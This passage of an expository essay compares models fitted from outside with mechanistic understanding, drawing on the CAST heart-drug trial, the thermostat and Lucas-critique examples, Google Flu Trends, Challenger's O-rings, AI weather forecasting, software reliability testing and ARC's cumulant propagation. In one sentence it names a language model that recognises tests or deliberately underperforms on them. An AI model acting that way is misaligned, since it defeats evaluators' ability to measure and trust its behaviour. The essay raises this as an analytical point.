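What the engineer measures also matters. Oil and gas flowing up a vertical pipe often arrive in surges. Skogestad describes how a simple controller can steady the flow by adjusting the exit valve according to the pressure at the bottom of the pipe. Using the pressure at the top, which is easier to measure, does not work because that pressure at first responds in the wrong direction. Neither a more sophisticated controller nor an estimate of the bottom pressure from the top pressure solves the problem. The controller needed almost no model, but someone had to understand the pipe well enough to put the sensor in the right place.

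### What trials can tell doctors without a mechanism

Doctors often use treatments without knowing how they work. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a drug that is safe and effective even if nobody knows its mechanism, as *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)* notes. The label on paracetamol states that its precise mechanism "is not established", according to *Mechanism of action, potency and efficacy*. Doctors rely instead on controlled trials, in which some patients receive the treatment, others receive a placebo or another treatment, and researchers compare the results. Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, call such a trial a "black box" with respect to the treatment's inner workings.

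Lithium shows both the value and the drawbacks of this approach. It is the first-choice drug for preventing relapses in bipolar disorder, although *The Mechanisms of Lithium Action* reports that researchers have not fully explained its effects after three-quarters of a century. *At 75 Years, Is Lithium the Gold Standard in Bipolar Disorder?* points out that doctors therefore have no laboratory test to predict who will respond, and chemists have no rational way to design a better version.

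In the 1980s, by contrast, doctors trusted the mechanism of some heart drugs before anyone had tested whether the drugs helped patients live longer. After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that begin before the main pumping chamber has filled. These can lead to fibrillation, a chaotic electrical state that soon kills unless a shock restores a normal rhythm. Patients with extra beats were also more likely to die suddenly. Drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, so doctors prescribed them widely, believing they would save lives.

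The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began testing that belief at 27 clinical centres in 1987. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), investigators recruited heart-attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour but few or no symptoms. Patients first tried the drugs to see whether one would suppress the extra beats. A drug did so for 1,727 of the 2,309 patients recruited by March 1989, and the investigators randomly assigned only those patients to an active drug or a placebo.

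After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking matching placebo (3.0%). The investigators stopped this part of the trial. Journal Watch (1991) reported a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, or roughly one extra death for every 20 patients treated. A third drug, moricizine, stayed in the trial longer and also gave poor results.

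Every patient in the comparison had already responded to a drug, so the drugs had suppressed the extra beats as intended. If those beats had only been a sign of a damaged heart, suppressing them would not have changed the death rate. Instead the death rate more than doubled, so the drugs must also have done harm in some way the model did not include. Later researchers attributed the deaths to poor blood supply and scarring in the patients' hearts, according to *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias*.

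Someone who knows only part of a mechanism can therefore get even the direction of an effect wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that suppressing the extra beats saved 10 patients in every thousand. The drugs would then have had to kill 56 in every thousand in some other way to produce the 46 extra deaths per thousand in the preliminary figures. Someone who studied only the suppression of extra beats, however carefully, would have recommended the drugs.

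Doctors did get feedback from heart monitors, which could show that the extra beats had gone but not that the drugs were causing deaths. They were unlikely to learn this from their own experience either. A doctor with 20 patients like those in CAST would expect about 1.5 deaths in ten months with the drugs and 0.6 without them, a difference far too small to notice.

Howick and colleagues treat CAST as a warning against relying on partly understood mechanisms. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) describes a different reading by the philosopher Bennett Holman. The cardiologist Bernard Lown, a leading supporter of the idea that extra heartbeats trigger sudden death, had himself warned that only a minority of patients needed treatment to suppress them. But the FDA and drug companies held a conference that accepted suppression of extra beats, rather than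 survival, as the measure of success in the trials needed for approval. According to Holman, the chair had industry funding and prevented critical discussion, which made a disputed hypothesis look like a consensus.

If Holman is right, CAST is stronger evidence against this use of mechanistic reasoning than against mechanistic reasoning in general. *The use of mechanistic reasoning in assessing coronavirus interventions* sets a much higher standard. Experiments should show that the mechanism exists and that strengthening and blocking it both have measurable effects, preferably by several methods. Before CAST, researchers knew that extra beats predicted death, but they had no such experimental evidence that removing them would prevent it.

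### When is it worth looking inside?

Building a mechanistic model takes work, even when the model would be useful. Wentworth, who proposed the gearbox test, compares such models to capital investments, which cost a lot at first and pay off through repeated use. One of his examples is a maze. A person can get through it by trying paths and turning back at dead ends, or can first look for a long chain of walls with a single gap. Any route from one side of the chain to the other has to go through that gap, so finding it helps with every later journey that crosses the chain. Suppose trial and error takes ten minutes per journey, and two hours spent studying the walls would cut that to two minutes. After 15 journeys, the time saved would equal the time spent studying, provided the walls stay in place.

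Wentworth also describes an experiment in which groups of people adjusted the weights on a wheel to make it roll down a ramp as quickly as possible. They often found very good settings but hardly improved at predicting how other settings would perform. Knowing the physics would have let them recalculate the settings for a new ramp, but they had no reason to work it out because they had only one wheel and one ramp.

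Some systems are never worth the time it would take to understand them. A large online service may run on thousands of machines, using software from many suppliers that changes every week. When one machine crashes, an engineer might spend days tracing the cause through unfamiliar code, only to find a fault that will never recur. It is often better to make the service retry the request on another machine, which also protects it against crashes with other causes. A popular website receives strange error reports from people with outdated browsers or faulty extensions. Engineers could explain most of these reports individually, but new ones arrive faster than anyone could explain them, so engineers count the errors and investigate only those that become common.

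These cases fit Wentworth's argument, since an investment is bad if it wears out before its benefits outweigh the effort put into it. Another objection is that black-box methods are also reusable. Someone who learns to run randomised comparisons can use them to test advertisements and later medicines. Wentworth accepts that learning the method is an investment, but each result applies only to the system that produced it and loses its value when that system changes.

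Sometimes understanding a system takes less work from the start than trial and error. Engineers designing a calculator, for example, work out how to connect the transistors rather than connecting them at random until the sums come out right. Chip designers often combine the two approaches by starting with a circuit they understand and then letting a program search for small improvements.

*Stop worrying and love the black box*, an essay about teaching engineering, adds that knowing how a tool works doesn't always help, even when the tool can fail. Sometimes users only need to know how to recognise a failure and what to do next. The essay argues that engineering courses usually assume students must understand a method to use it safely, but that in most cases they don't need to.

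### Conditions for leaving the box closed

An engineer can reasonably ignore what is inside a system if the question is only about outputs that someone has measured, and if these conditions hold:

- The mechanism is stable. The resistors keep their values, for example, and nobody swaps the processor for one that takes a different time to multiply.
- The inputs stay within the range that someone has tested. Outside that range, a model fitted to past behaviour can fail without warning.
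- Feedback is frequent and cheap, and it measures the result that matters. It also has to arrive early enough for someone to correct an error before it does serious damage.
- Failures are tolerable. An online service can lose one machine in a thousand, but a patient cannot undo a fatal reaction to a drug.

A system does not always have to meet every condition fully, because strength in one can make up for weakness in another. Cruise control copes with changes in the car's mass because it measures the speed continuously. Thévenin's equivalent needs no feedback as long as the components stay the same. Even an unreliable black box may be good enough if someone can easily check each output before using it. But when a failure would be intolerable and feedback would come too late, the engineer needs good reason to expect that the mechanism will stay stable and the inputs will stay within the tested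 range. That usually requires knowing something about the inside.

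## Why do models fitted from outside fail when conditions change?

A model fitted from outside often depends on conditions it doesn't represent. It predicts well while those conditions last, so nobody can tell from its past accuracy that they are about to end. The heating in an ordinary house is one example.

### A furnace that seems to do nothing

Suppose each litre of oil that a furnace burns in a day keeps the house 5°C warmer than the air outside. If V is the outdoor temperature and M is the number of litres, the indoor temperature T is

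T = V + 5M.

A thermostat set to 20° adjusts the fuel to suit the weather, and the owner's records look like this:

| Outdoor temperature | Oil burned | Indoor temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 4 litres | 20° |
| 5° | 3 litres | 20° |
| 10° | 2 litres | 20° |
| 15° | 1 litre | 20° |

Anyone who had only these records would find no connection between oil use and indoor temperature. The simplest model that fits them is T = 20, and its predictions will stay correct as long as the thermostat works. If the owner turned off the furnace to save money on a 0° day, the house would cool to 0°, but the model would still predict 20°.

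Adding the weather to the model doesn't help. The thermostat always makes 5M equal to 20 − V, so the records fit

T = 20 + c(5M + V − 20)

equally well for any value of c, because the part in brackets is always zero. If c is 0, neither oil nor weather has any effect, and if c is 1, the formula is the true one. A century of such records could not determine c, which means that it is not identifiable from them. A slightly faulty thermostat can make things worse. If it burned only 3.8 litres on the 0° day, the house would be at 19°, and the records would suggest that burning more oil makes a house colder.

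The owner can find c in a day by overriding the thermostat and burning 2 litres when it is 0° outside. The house settles at 10°, which is possible only if c is 1. This is still an experiment from outside, since nobody has opened the furnace. It works because it is an intervention, so the weather no longer determines how much oil the furnace burns that day.

The economist Milton Friedman used the thermostat to explain why growth in the US money supply had stopped predicting inflation. In a passage reproduced in *The success of monetarism and the death of the correlation*, he wrote that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, seemed to have acquired a thermostat around 1985, meaning that it had begun adjusting the money supply to offset other influences on prices. The economist Nick Rowe used the example of a driver who presses the pedal harder on hills to keep a steady speed. In a passage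 quoted by Washington Monthly, he pointed out that a good driver leaves no correlation between pedal and speed. Any remaining variation comes from the driver's misjudgements of the hills, so even a clever statistical analysis of it would measure those misjudgements rather than the engine.

### People who respond to the policy

The furnace works the same way whoever controls it, but people may not. In the 1970s many economists advised governments on policy using large statistical models fitted to past data. Robert Lucas objected in 1976 that the equations in these models summarised people's decisions, and that people would decide differently under a different policy. *The Lucas Critique Revisited* (2013) explains that once policymakers try to exploit a relationship that economists have estimated, they cannot rely on it to persist. Lucas acknowledged that the point was not entirely new.

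The usual example is the relationship between inflation and unemployment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that unemployment falls only when prices rise faster than people expected, because employers then find that the wages they agreed are cheap. If π is inflation and e is the inflation people expect, both in per cent, unemployment might be

u = 5 − 0.5(π − e).

When a government has kept inflation around 2%, people expect 2%. An economist who fits a line to the data gets u = 6 − 0.5π, where u is unemployment and π is inflation, both in percent. That line predicts that inflation of 6% would cut unemployment to 3%. If the government tries it, unemployment does fall to 3% at first. But once people expect 6% inflation, unemployment returns to 5%, and the country has higher inflation and no more jobs than before. A short experiment would also have misled the government, because it would have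 ended before expectations caught up.

How much behaviour shifts in practice is an empirical question. Many Keynesian economists doubted that such shifts explained why inflation and unemployment both rose in the 1970s, and some tried to measure the shifts.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends relied on data from Google's search engine, which the company kept changing. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reports the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, usually about two weeks late. Google wanted to estimate the current share from what people were searching for. Its engineers compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 data points from the CDC's reports and chose 45 terms that matched well.

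With so many candidates, some matches were bound to be coincidences. If only one term in a million had tracked the flu by chance, there would have been 50 of them, more than Google used. The engineers removed some obvious ones by hand, such as searches about high-school basketball, which is also played in winter. But the model still relied partly on winter, a misleading cue of a kind that learned systems often pick up. When a new strain of flu spread outside the usual season in 2009, Flu Trends missed it completely, and Google revised the model.

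The revised version erred in the other direction, with estimates that were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013. It overestimated by more than 50% in the 2011–12 season, and early in 2013 it estimated more than twice as many visits as the CDC reported.

Changes to Google's own search engine are a more likely cause of the model's errors than alarming news coverage, which most commentators blamed. News coverage might have made healthy people search for flu, but one winter's news could hardly explain errors that lasted two years. In June 2011 Google announced that it was suggesting additional search terms to users, and in February 2012 that it had begun listing possible diagnoses for people who typed in symptoms such as "fever" and "cough". Someone with a cold who would once have made a single search might now click through to flu treatments. Searches for flu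 treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the model's errors, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Outsiders could not check directly because Google never published the model's 45 search terms. Google's search blog reported 86 changes to the search engine in June and July 2012 alone, and the engineers making them had no particular reason to think about flu.

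Flu Trends missed the CDC's figure by an average of 0.49 percentage points, while a much simpler forecast, based on the CDC's own earlier reports and adjusted for the time of year, missed by 0.31. Combining the two and using feedback from Flu Trends' recent errors to correct its estimates reduced the average error to 0.23. None of these methods included any account of how flu spreads.

### The Space Shuttle's O-rings

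In January 1986 the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart just over a minute after launch, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas had escaped through it. Gas had eroded some of the O-rings on earlier flights, and NASA had decided that the damage was acceptable.

The physicist Richard Feynman examined the reasoning behind that decision in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the accident. On an earlier flight, gas had eaten a third of the way through an O-ring's radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut one full radius deep. Officials concluded that they had a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge designed to carry three times its normal load undamaged. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the normal load, the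 bridge has no safety factor, because the design has already failed. The O-rings, likewise, were not designed to erode at all.

Officials also had a mathematical model of the erosion, which used reasonable physics to calculate how much heat a jet of gas would deliver to the ring. The modellers then assumed that erosion depth depended only on this heat, raised to the power 0.58. They got the exponent by fitting a line to data on a similar material, and they adjusted other constants until the results matched the erosion they had seen.

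The formula looked reassuring, since it implied that the heat would have to increase more than sixfold to make the erosion three times as deep. But Feynman wrote that there was "nothing much so wrong with this as believing the answer". The data points were scattered, some at twice the depth the formula predicted and others at half. If a ring can erode twice as deeply as predicted, doubling the heat is enough to use up the whole margin. Nobody could predict the heat either, because the strength of the jet depended on holes in the putty that protected the joint.

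The formula also left out the temperature of the rubber. The coldest previous launch had been at 53°F (12°C), and *Challenger* took off at about 36°F (2°C). Rubber springs back slowly when it is cold, so the rings did not close the gap in the joint. Engineers at the booster manufacturer had measured this effect before the accident. More data on erosion in warmer weather would have made the curve more precise without revealing the danger.

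Feynman contrasted this with the usual way of developing an aircraft engine. Engineers first find out what the materials can stand, then test parts such as bearings separately, and only then put the engine together. When something goes wrong, they have a good chance of knowing which part failed and why.

### Forecasting weather that has never happened

Weather forecasters can compare the two kinds of model much more thoroughly, because both predict the same quantities and the results arrive within days.

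A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and starts from an estimate of the current temperature, pressure, wind and humidity in each cell. It uses the equations for how air moves and exchanges heat to calculate conditions a few minutes later, then repeats this until it reaches the day being forecast. Many clouds are smaller than a cell, so modellers represent their effects with approximate formulas. The best-known model of this kind comes from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

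A learned weather model is a neural network with no equations of motion written into it. Developers usually train it on ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, to predict the state of the atmosphere six or twelve hours after a given state. To forecast further ahead, it uses each prediction as the next input. It runs in minutes on a single graphics chip, whereas ECMWF's physics-based model needs a supercomputer. But it still depends partly on physics, because ECMWF made ERA5 by combining observations with a physics-based model.

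On average, learned models now forecast the weather better than physics-based models. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 73 papers, cites two of the best-known results. Google's GraphCast beat ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast (HRES) on 90% of 1,380 measures. A later Google model, GenCast, produces an ensemble, a set of different forecasts showing the range of possible weather. It beat ECMWF's ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 measures. But these scores come mostly from ordinary days, and people need forecasts most when the weather is extreme.

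Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested whether learned models can predict weather outside the range of their training data. For each land cell and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. They then identified every case in 2020 that broke one of these records, a total of 162,751 for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind. A single heatwave can break records in many cells. Over the whole year, GraphCast and another learned model, FuXi, forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times, but on the record-breaking cases HRES did better than all three learned models tested at almost every lead time. The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather exceeded the old record, as if a soft limit kept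 their forecasts near the old extremes.

Much of this pattern has another explanation. Developers trained these models to produce a single forecast with the smallest possible squared error, which is the average of the likely outcomes. Suppose a perfect forecaster knows that temperatures on a certain kind of day follow a bell curve with an average of 38° and a standard deviation of 2°. The best forecast by this standard is always 38°. But the days that turn out hotter than 40° average about 41°, so on those days the forecast seems 3° too low. On days hotter than 42°, it seems 4.7° too low. The apparent error grows with the severity of the heat even though the forecaster has made no mistake. HRES forecasts come from a single simulation, so they are not averaged in this way.

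Zhang and colleagues recognised part of this problem and also compared cases in which both models had forecast a record. HRES still performed better in those cases. But *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applied the same statistical recalibration to every model's forecasts and found that GraphCast and FuXi then gave more information about extremes than HRES in most settings, even at record-breaking thresholds.

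Ensembles can avoid the problem by giving a record some probability even when their average falls short of it. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two of Google's learned ensembles with ECMWF's for 2022. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of that year's heat records were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9–17% for Google's WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for an operational version of GenCast. The gap was smaller at 5,778 weather stations, where the learned ensembles missed 50–52% of records and ECMWF's missed 62–63%.

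Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, tested four learned ensembles with a score that penalises both missed records and false alarms. In forecasts two days ahead, all four beat ECMWF's ensemble, by 18–34% for heat records and 34–41% for cold. For wind records, three were 16–19% better and one was 29% worse. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's advantage on heat came from cases in which no record was broken and it had given one a lower probability than ECMWF's ensemble had. Avoiding false alarms is valuable, but it is poor evidence that a model can predict unprecedented heat.

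Even the list of records depends on which data researchers treat as the truth. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the starting conditions of ECMWF's own forecasts, but only 317,268 were in both. When they used ERA5 as the truth, the learned ensembles lost much of their advantage. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison of single forecasts for 2020 and found that changing the reference data could reverse the ranking for temperature. But HRES, the physics-based model, predicted wind strength better on wind records with every reference they used. The evidence therefore no longer supports a general claim that learned models cannot forecast record heat, though the physics-based model still has some advantage for wind.

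### Storms removed from the training data

A local record is also a fairly weak test of extrapolation, because a temperature that is unprecedented in London may be ordinary in Madrid, and the same network was trained on both. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, set a harder test by controlling the training data. They trained FourCastNet, a learned weather model, on data from 1979 to 2015, after removing every sample in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so this removed roughly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 and above. For comparison, they trained other versions on all the data, or on an equally small set that included the strong storms.

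They then tested the models on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. The versions trained on strong storms forecast them fairly well. In forecasts from the version trained without them, storms strengthened until their pressure neared 988 hPa, then strengthened much more slowly, and the pressure barely fell below 980. It predicted that storms already stronger than this at the start of the forecast would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds increased by 85 miles an hour in a day, it forecast a moderate Category 3 storm instead of a Category 5. Its scores on global weather were about the same as those of the other versions, so nobody could have detected the problem from its average performance.

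Sun and colleagues also removed strong storms from the training data for one ocean at a time. A model trained with strong storms in the Pacific but none in the North Atlantic still predicted that the tested Atlantic storms would intensify, and the reverse test also worked. In the western Pacific, the model matched the fully trained one on 3 of 13 storms. Some of what the network learned in one ocean therefore applied in the other. The 2024 floods in Dubai may be another example. GraphCast predicted the rainfall well although it was unprecedented there, and Pedram Hassanzadeh, one of the researchers, told Smart Cities Dive (2026) that a model can forecast such an event if similar ones have occurred elsewhere.

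The transfer had limits that make physical sense. Every version of FourCastNet was trained on storms with very low pressure outside the tropics, but this did not help it forecast tropical ones. Tropical cyclones get their energy from heat released by condensing water, while storms at higher latitudes get theirs from contrasts between warm and cold air. Pressure and wind are also related differently in the two.

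In a tropical cyclone that relationship is quite strict. Away from friction with the surface, the pull towards the low pressure at the centre must balance the effects of the air's circular path and the Earth's rotation:

g S = V²/r + f V.

Here V is the wind speed, r is the distance from the centre, g is the strength of gravity, f depends on latitude, and S is the slope of a surface of equal pressure. For a wind of 50 metres per second, 50 km from the centre and at 20° latitude, the surface must rise about 5 metres per kilometre outwards. ERA5 satisfies this balance. FourCastNet's forecasts did not satisfy it within about 200 km of the centre, even in the version whose training data included every storm. So a model can forecast a storm's intensity fairly well without having learned the physics that links the storm's wind to its pressure.

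More recent models come closer. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that in WeatherNext 2's forecasts the rank correlation between a cyclone's strongest wind and its lowest pressure was −0.83, compared with −0.88 in ECMWF's reference data, though this correlation is a looser test than the balance equation. WeatherNext 2 also predicted the positions of about 90% of 41 storms in 2025 better than ECMWF's ensemble, but its peak winds were still too weak. However, *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reported that the learned model Pangu-Weather beat physics-based models on storm tracks overall but did worse on the rare storms that turned suddenly.

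### Which parts stay fixed?

Mechanistic models also fail when conditions change if they leave out a mechanism or use the wrong value for a constant. The doctors who used the drugs tested in CAST had a mechanistic explanation for them, but it left out how the drugs killed patients. ECMWF's ensemble is based on the laws of motion and still missed about two in five heat records.

A simple statistical correction fixed much of that failure. Wessel and colleagues compared ECMWF's forecasts for 2018 and 2019 with what happened, fitted an adjustment for each place, and applied it to the forecasts for 2022. The share of heat records that exceeded every forecast fell to 9–16%, about the same as for the learned ensembles, though the corrected forecasts overestimated how often records would occur. Messori and colleagues found that such hybrids of physics and machine learning gave some of the largest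 and most consistent improvements. But the correction assumes that the physics-based model will keep making the same errors, so someone may have to fit it again when ECMWF changes the model.

The furnace example shows that a mechanistic model can be easier to correct when conditions change. Suppose someone leaves the windows open, so that each litre of oil now warms the house by only 3°. An engineer using T = V + 5M will expect 20° when it is 0° outside and the furnace burns 4 litres, but the house will be at 12°. The engineer knows that the 5 depends on how well the house holds heat, so open windows should change only that number, and one new measurement is enough to correct it. The model T = 20 has no such number, because it combines the house, the weather and the thermostat in a single figure.

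Predicting the effect of a change requires knowing which relationships it will not alter. This is close to James Woodward's requirement that it be possible to alter one part of a mechanism separately from the others. The laws of motion are the same in a record heatwave as on a mild day, but an approximate formula for clouds, tuned to ordinary weather, may not be accurate in both. Lucas's critique led many economists to build their models from people's preferences instead of their past behaviour, in the hope that preferences would stay the same when policy changed, though this assumption can be wrong.

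Sun's method can check a fitted model before conditions change. Modellers leave out one ocean, season or period of policy, fit the model to the rest of the data, and test it on the part they left out. This tests the model only against the kinds of change that the existing data contain. No test on data from before 2011 could have shown how Google's new search suggestions would affect Flu Trends, because nobody had yet used them.

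## How much reliability can testing alone establish?

Moore's theorem means that no finite set of tests can identify a machine completely, but testers often need to show only that failures are rare. They can do this without knowing anything about the mechanism, as long as the tests are a fair sample of the conditions of use. But the number of tests needed grows in proportion to the reliability required, and for software that flies aircraft, it is more than anyone can run.

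### The rule of three

Suppose a machine fails on each trial with the same probability p, whatever happened on earlier trials. Its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident about p after such a clean record, a tester rules out every value that would have made the record less than 5% likely. The largest value that remains satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n independent trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. If 600 airbags from one factory all inflate in tests, the engineers can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 200 of the factory's airbags would fail.

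After n trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence and 4.6/n at 99%, so the higher confidence takes only about 50% more trials. Showing that the failure rate is ten times lower, at the same confidence, takes ten times as many trials, all without a failure.

### Tests have to resemble use

The rule applies only to trials like those in the test. Suppose an airline's booking program fails on every flight dated 29 February, and testers run it on a million bookings for 2025. They see no failures and conclude that it fails on fewer than three bookings in a million. But 2028 is a leap year, so the program will fail on about 2,700 bookings in a million that year.

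Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that a program's reliability depends on the environment it runs in. The same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to convert a figure measured in one environment into a figure for another. A language model that recognises tests or deliberately underperforms on them is an extreme case of this dependence.

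### A billion hours without a failure

A common requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation, which Littlewood and Strigini thought reasonable. Even at that rate, one critical system fitted to 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this requirement takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one unit. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, did a similar calculation at NASA for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure, and they can rarely afford more than ten copies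 of such expensive systems.

In practice, programmers fix each bug that testing reveals, and statisticians use models to predict how reliability will grow with each repair. Butler and Finelli applied one such model to a program that failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation requirement after 23 repairs. But a flight-control program that reads ten inputs a second would have to run for about 340,000 years before the 23rd bug appeared.

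Testing finds the frequent faults first, so the ones that remain are rare. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, testers increased the total running time almost twelvefold, but the average time between failures rose less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

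Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that the majority produce. If each version were wrong on one input in a million, and their errors were independent, two or more would be wrong together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Testers could measure the first rate and calculate the second. But when researchers ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

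Littlewood and Strigini say that versions may not fail independently because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a tenth of those and on nothing else. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on one input in a million, but they actually do so on one in 10,000. Testing can't show whether failures are independent at the reliability levels that aviation requires. In an example from Butler and Finelli, the versions fail together once in ten million hours, a thousand times more often than independence implies, and a century of testing would probably not reveal this.

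### What other evidence can add

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what someone should believe after watching a program run without failing. For a person who starts with no opinion about its failure rate, the probability that it will survive another t hours after t₀ failure-free hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the odds of another 1,000 are therefore even, and the odds of another million are about 1 in 1,000. Anyone who tests a program for 1,000 hours and then expects it to last a million must have believed something close to that before the test, and that earlier belief needs its own justification.

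A good record with similar projects doesn't justify much confidence in a new one. If a company's method has succeeded on all ten of its previous projects, the same kind of reasoning gives the next project a 1 in 12 chance of failure, even if it resembles the earlier ones.

Mathematical proof can establish more than testing because it covers every input. But a proof can contain errors, and it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may leave something out. Littlewood and Strigini expected better tools to reduce errors in proofs, but not omissions from the description. Combining proofs, testing and a good record gives more confidence than any of them alone, though in their view still far too little to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

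Mechanical engineers can allow for what they don't know by making a part stronger than it needs to be. This works when failures come from too much of something, such as load. Software tends to fail on particular combinations of events, so there is no obvious way to give it a similar safety margin.

The aviation guidelines of the time asked for good practice and documentation rather than setting a numerical limit on software errors, which Littlewood and Strigini considered insufficient. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

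The other option is to require less of the software. British nuclear guidelines barred assessors from assuming that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Demonstrating that failure rate takes 30,000 failure-free demands, or about seven months of testing if each demand takes ten minutes. Separate safety mechanisms must provide the rest of the protection. For software in general, Littlewood and Strigini recommended putting the dangerous functions in small, separate parts, which are easier to analyse.

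### Calculating instead of sampling

Someone who knows a mechanism can sometimes calculate what a tester would have to estimate from many trials. Take one unit of a neural network that replaces a negative input with zero, a step called ReLU. Suppose its input z follows a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. To find the average output, multiply each positive z by its probability density and add up the results:

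∫₀^∞ z e^(−z²/2) / √(2π) dz = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399.

A tester who didn't know the formula could draw random inputs and average the outputs. The outputs have a variance of 1/2 − 1/(2π), or about 0.341. Reducing the standard error to 1% of the mean would take about 21,400 draws, and reducing it to 0.1% would take over two million.

Knowing how a system works inside can reduce the number of samples needed by much more when the event is rare. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of an alarm that goes off only when three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the alarm goes off once in 10¹⁸ cases. Estimating that probability directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, whereas estimating the probability of each condition separately would take about three million in total.

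This is the same multiplication that went wrong for the three versions of a program. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for ways to predict an AI system's behaviour from its weights, hopes to analyse the system to establish independence instead of assuming it.

### Following a distribution through a network

In May 2026 ARC published a method that does such a calculation for whole networks (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*). The method takes the weights of one particular multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next, and estimates the network's average output over Gaussian inputs. The weights are random, as they are before training.

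The method, called cumulant propagation, follows the whole distribution of inputs through the network in summary form. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a distribution. The first-order ones are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, which measure how far pairs of quantities vary together. Third-order cumulants measure lopsidedness, among other things. For a Gaussian distribution, every cumulant above the second order is zero, so a short list describes anything close to a Gaussian quite well. The calculation goes as follows:

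1. List the cumulants of the inputs. Each input has mean 0 and variance 1, and all the other cumulants are zero.
2. Update the list for the first layer's weights. This step has exact rules. For instance, the mean of 2a − b is twice the mean of a minus the mean of b.
3. Update it again for the ReLU step. Here the method replaces ReLU with a polynomial that approximates it well for Gaussian inputs, works out the new cumulants from the old ones, and drops terms that should be small.
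4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each further layer, apply the final weights, and read off the means.

The method never runs an input through the network. A small example shows why it has to track more than means. Let x be a Gaussian input, and let two units compute a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x). Two units in the next layer compute ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(a + b). The table gives each next-layer unit's average output if the calculation treats a − b and a + b as Gaussian.

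| What the calculation tracks | Mean of ReLU(a − b) | Mean of ReLU(a + b) |
|---|---|---|
| Means and variances | 0.329 | 0.871 |
| Means, variances and covariances | 0.399 | 0.824 |
| True value | 0.399 | 0.798 |

Whenever a is positive, b is zero, so the two are not independent, and ignoring their covariance gives wrong answers for both a − b and a + b. Including the covariance gives exactly the right answer for a − b, which equals x, but still overestimates the mean for a + b by 3%. This error remains because a + b equals |x|, which is never negative and has a skewed distribution, so the next correction has to come from third-order cumulants.

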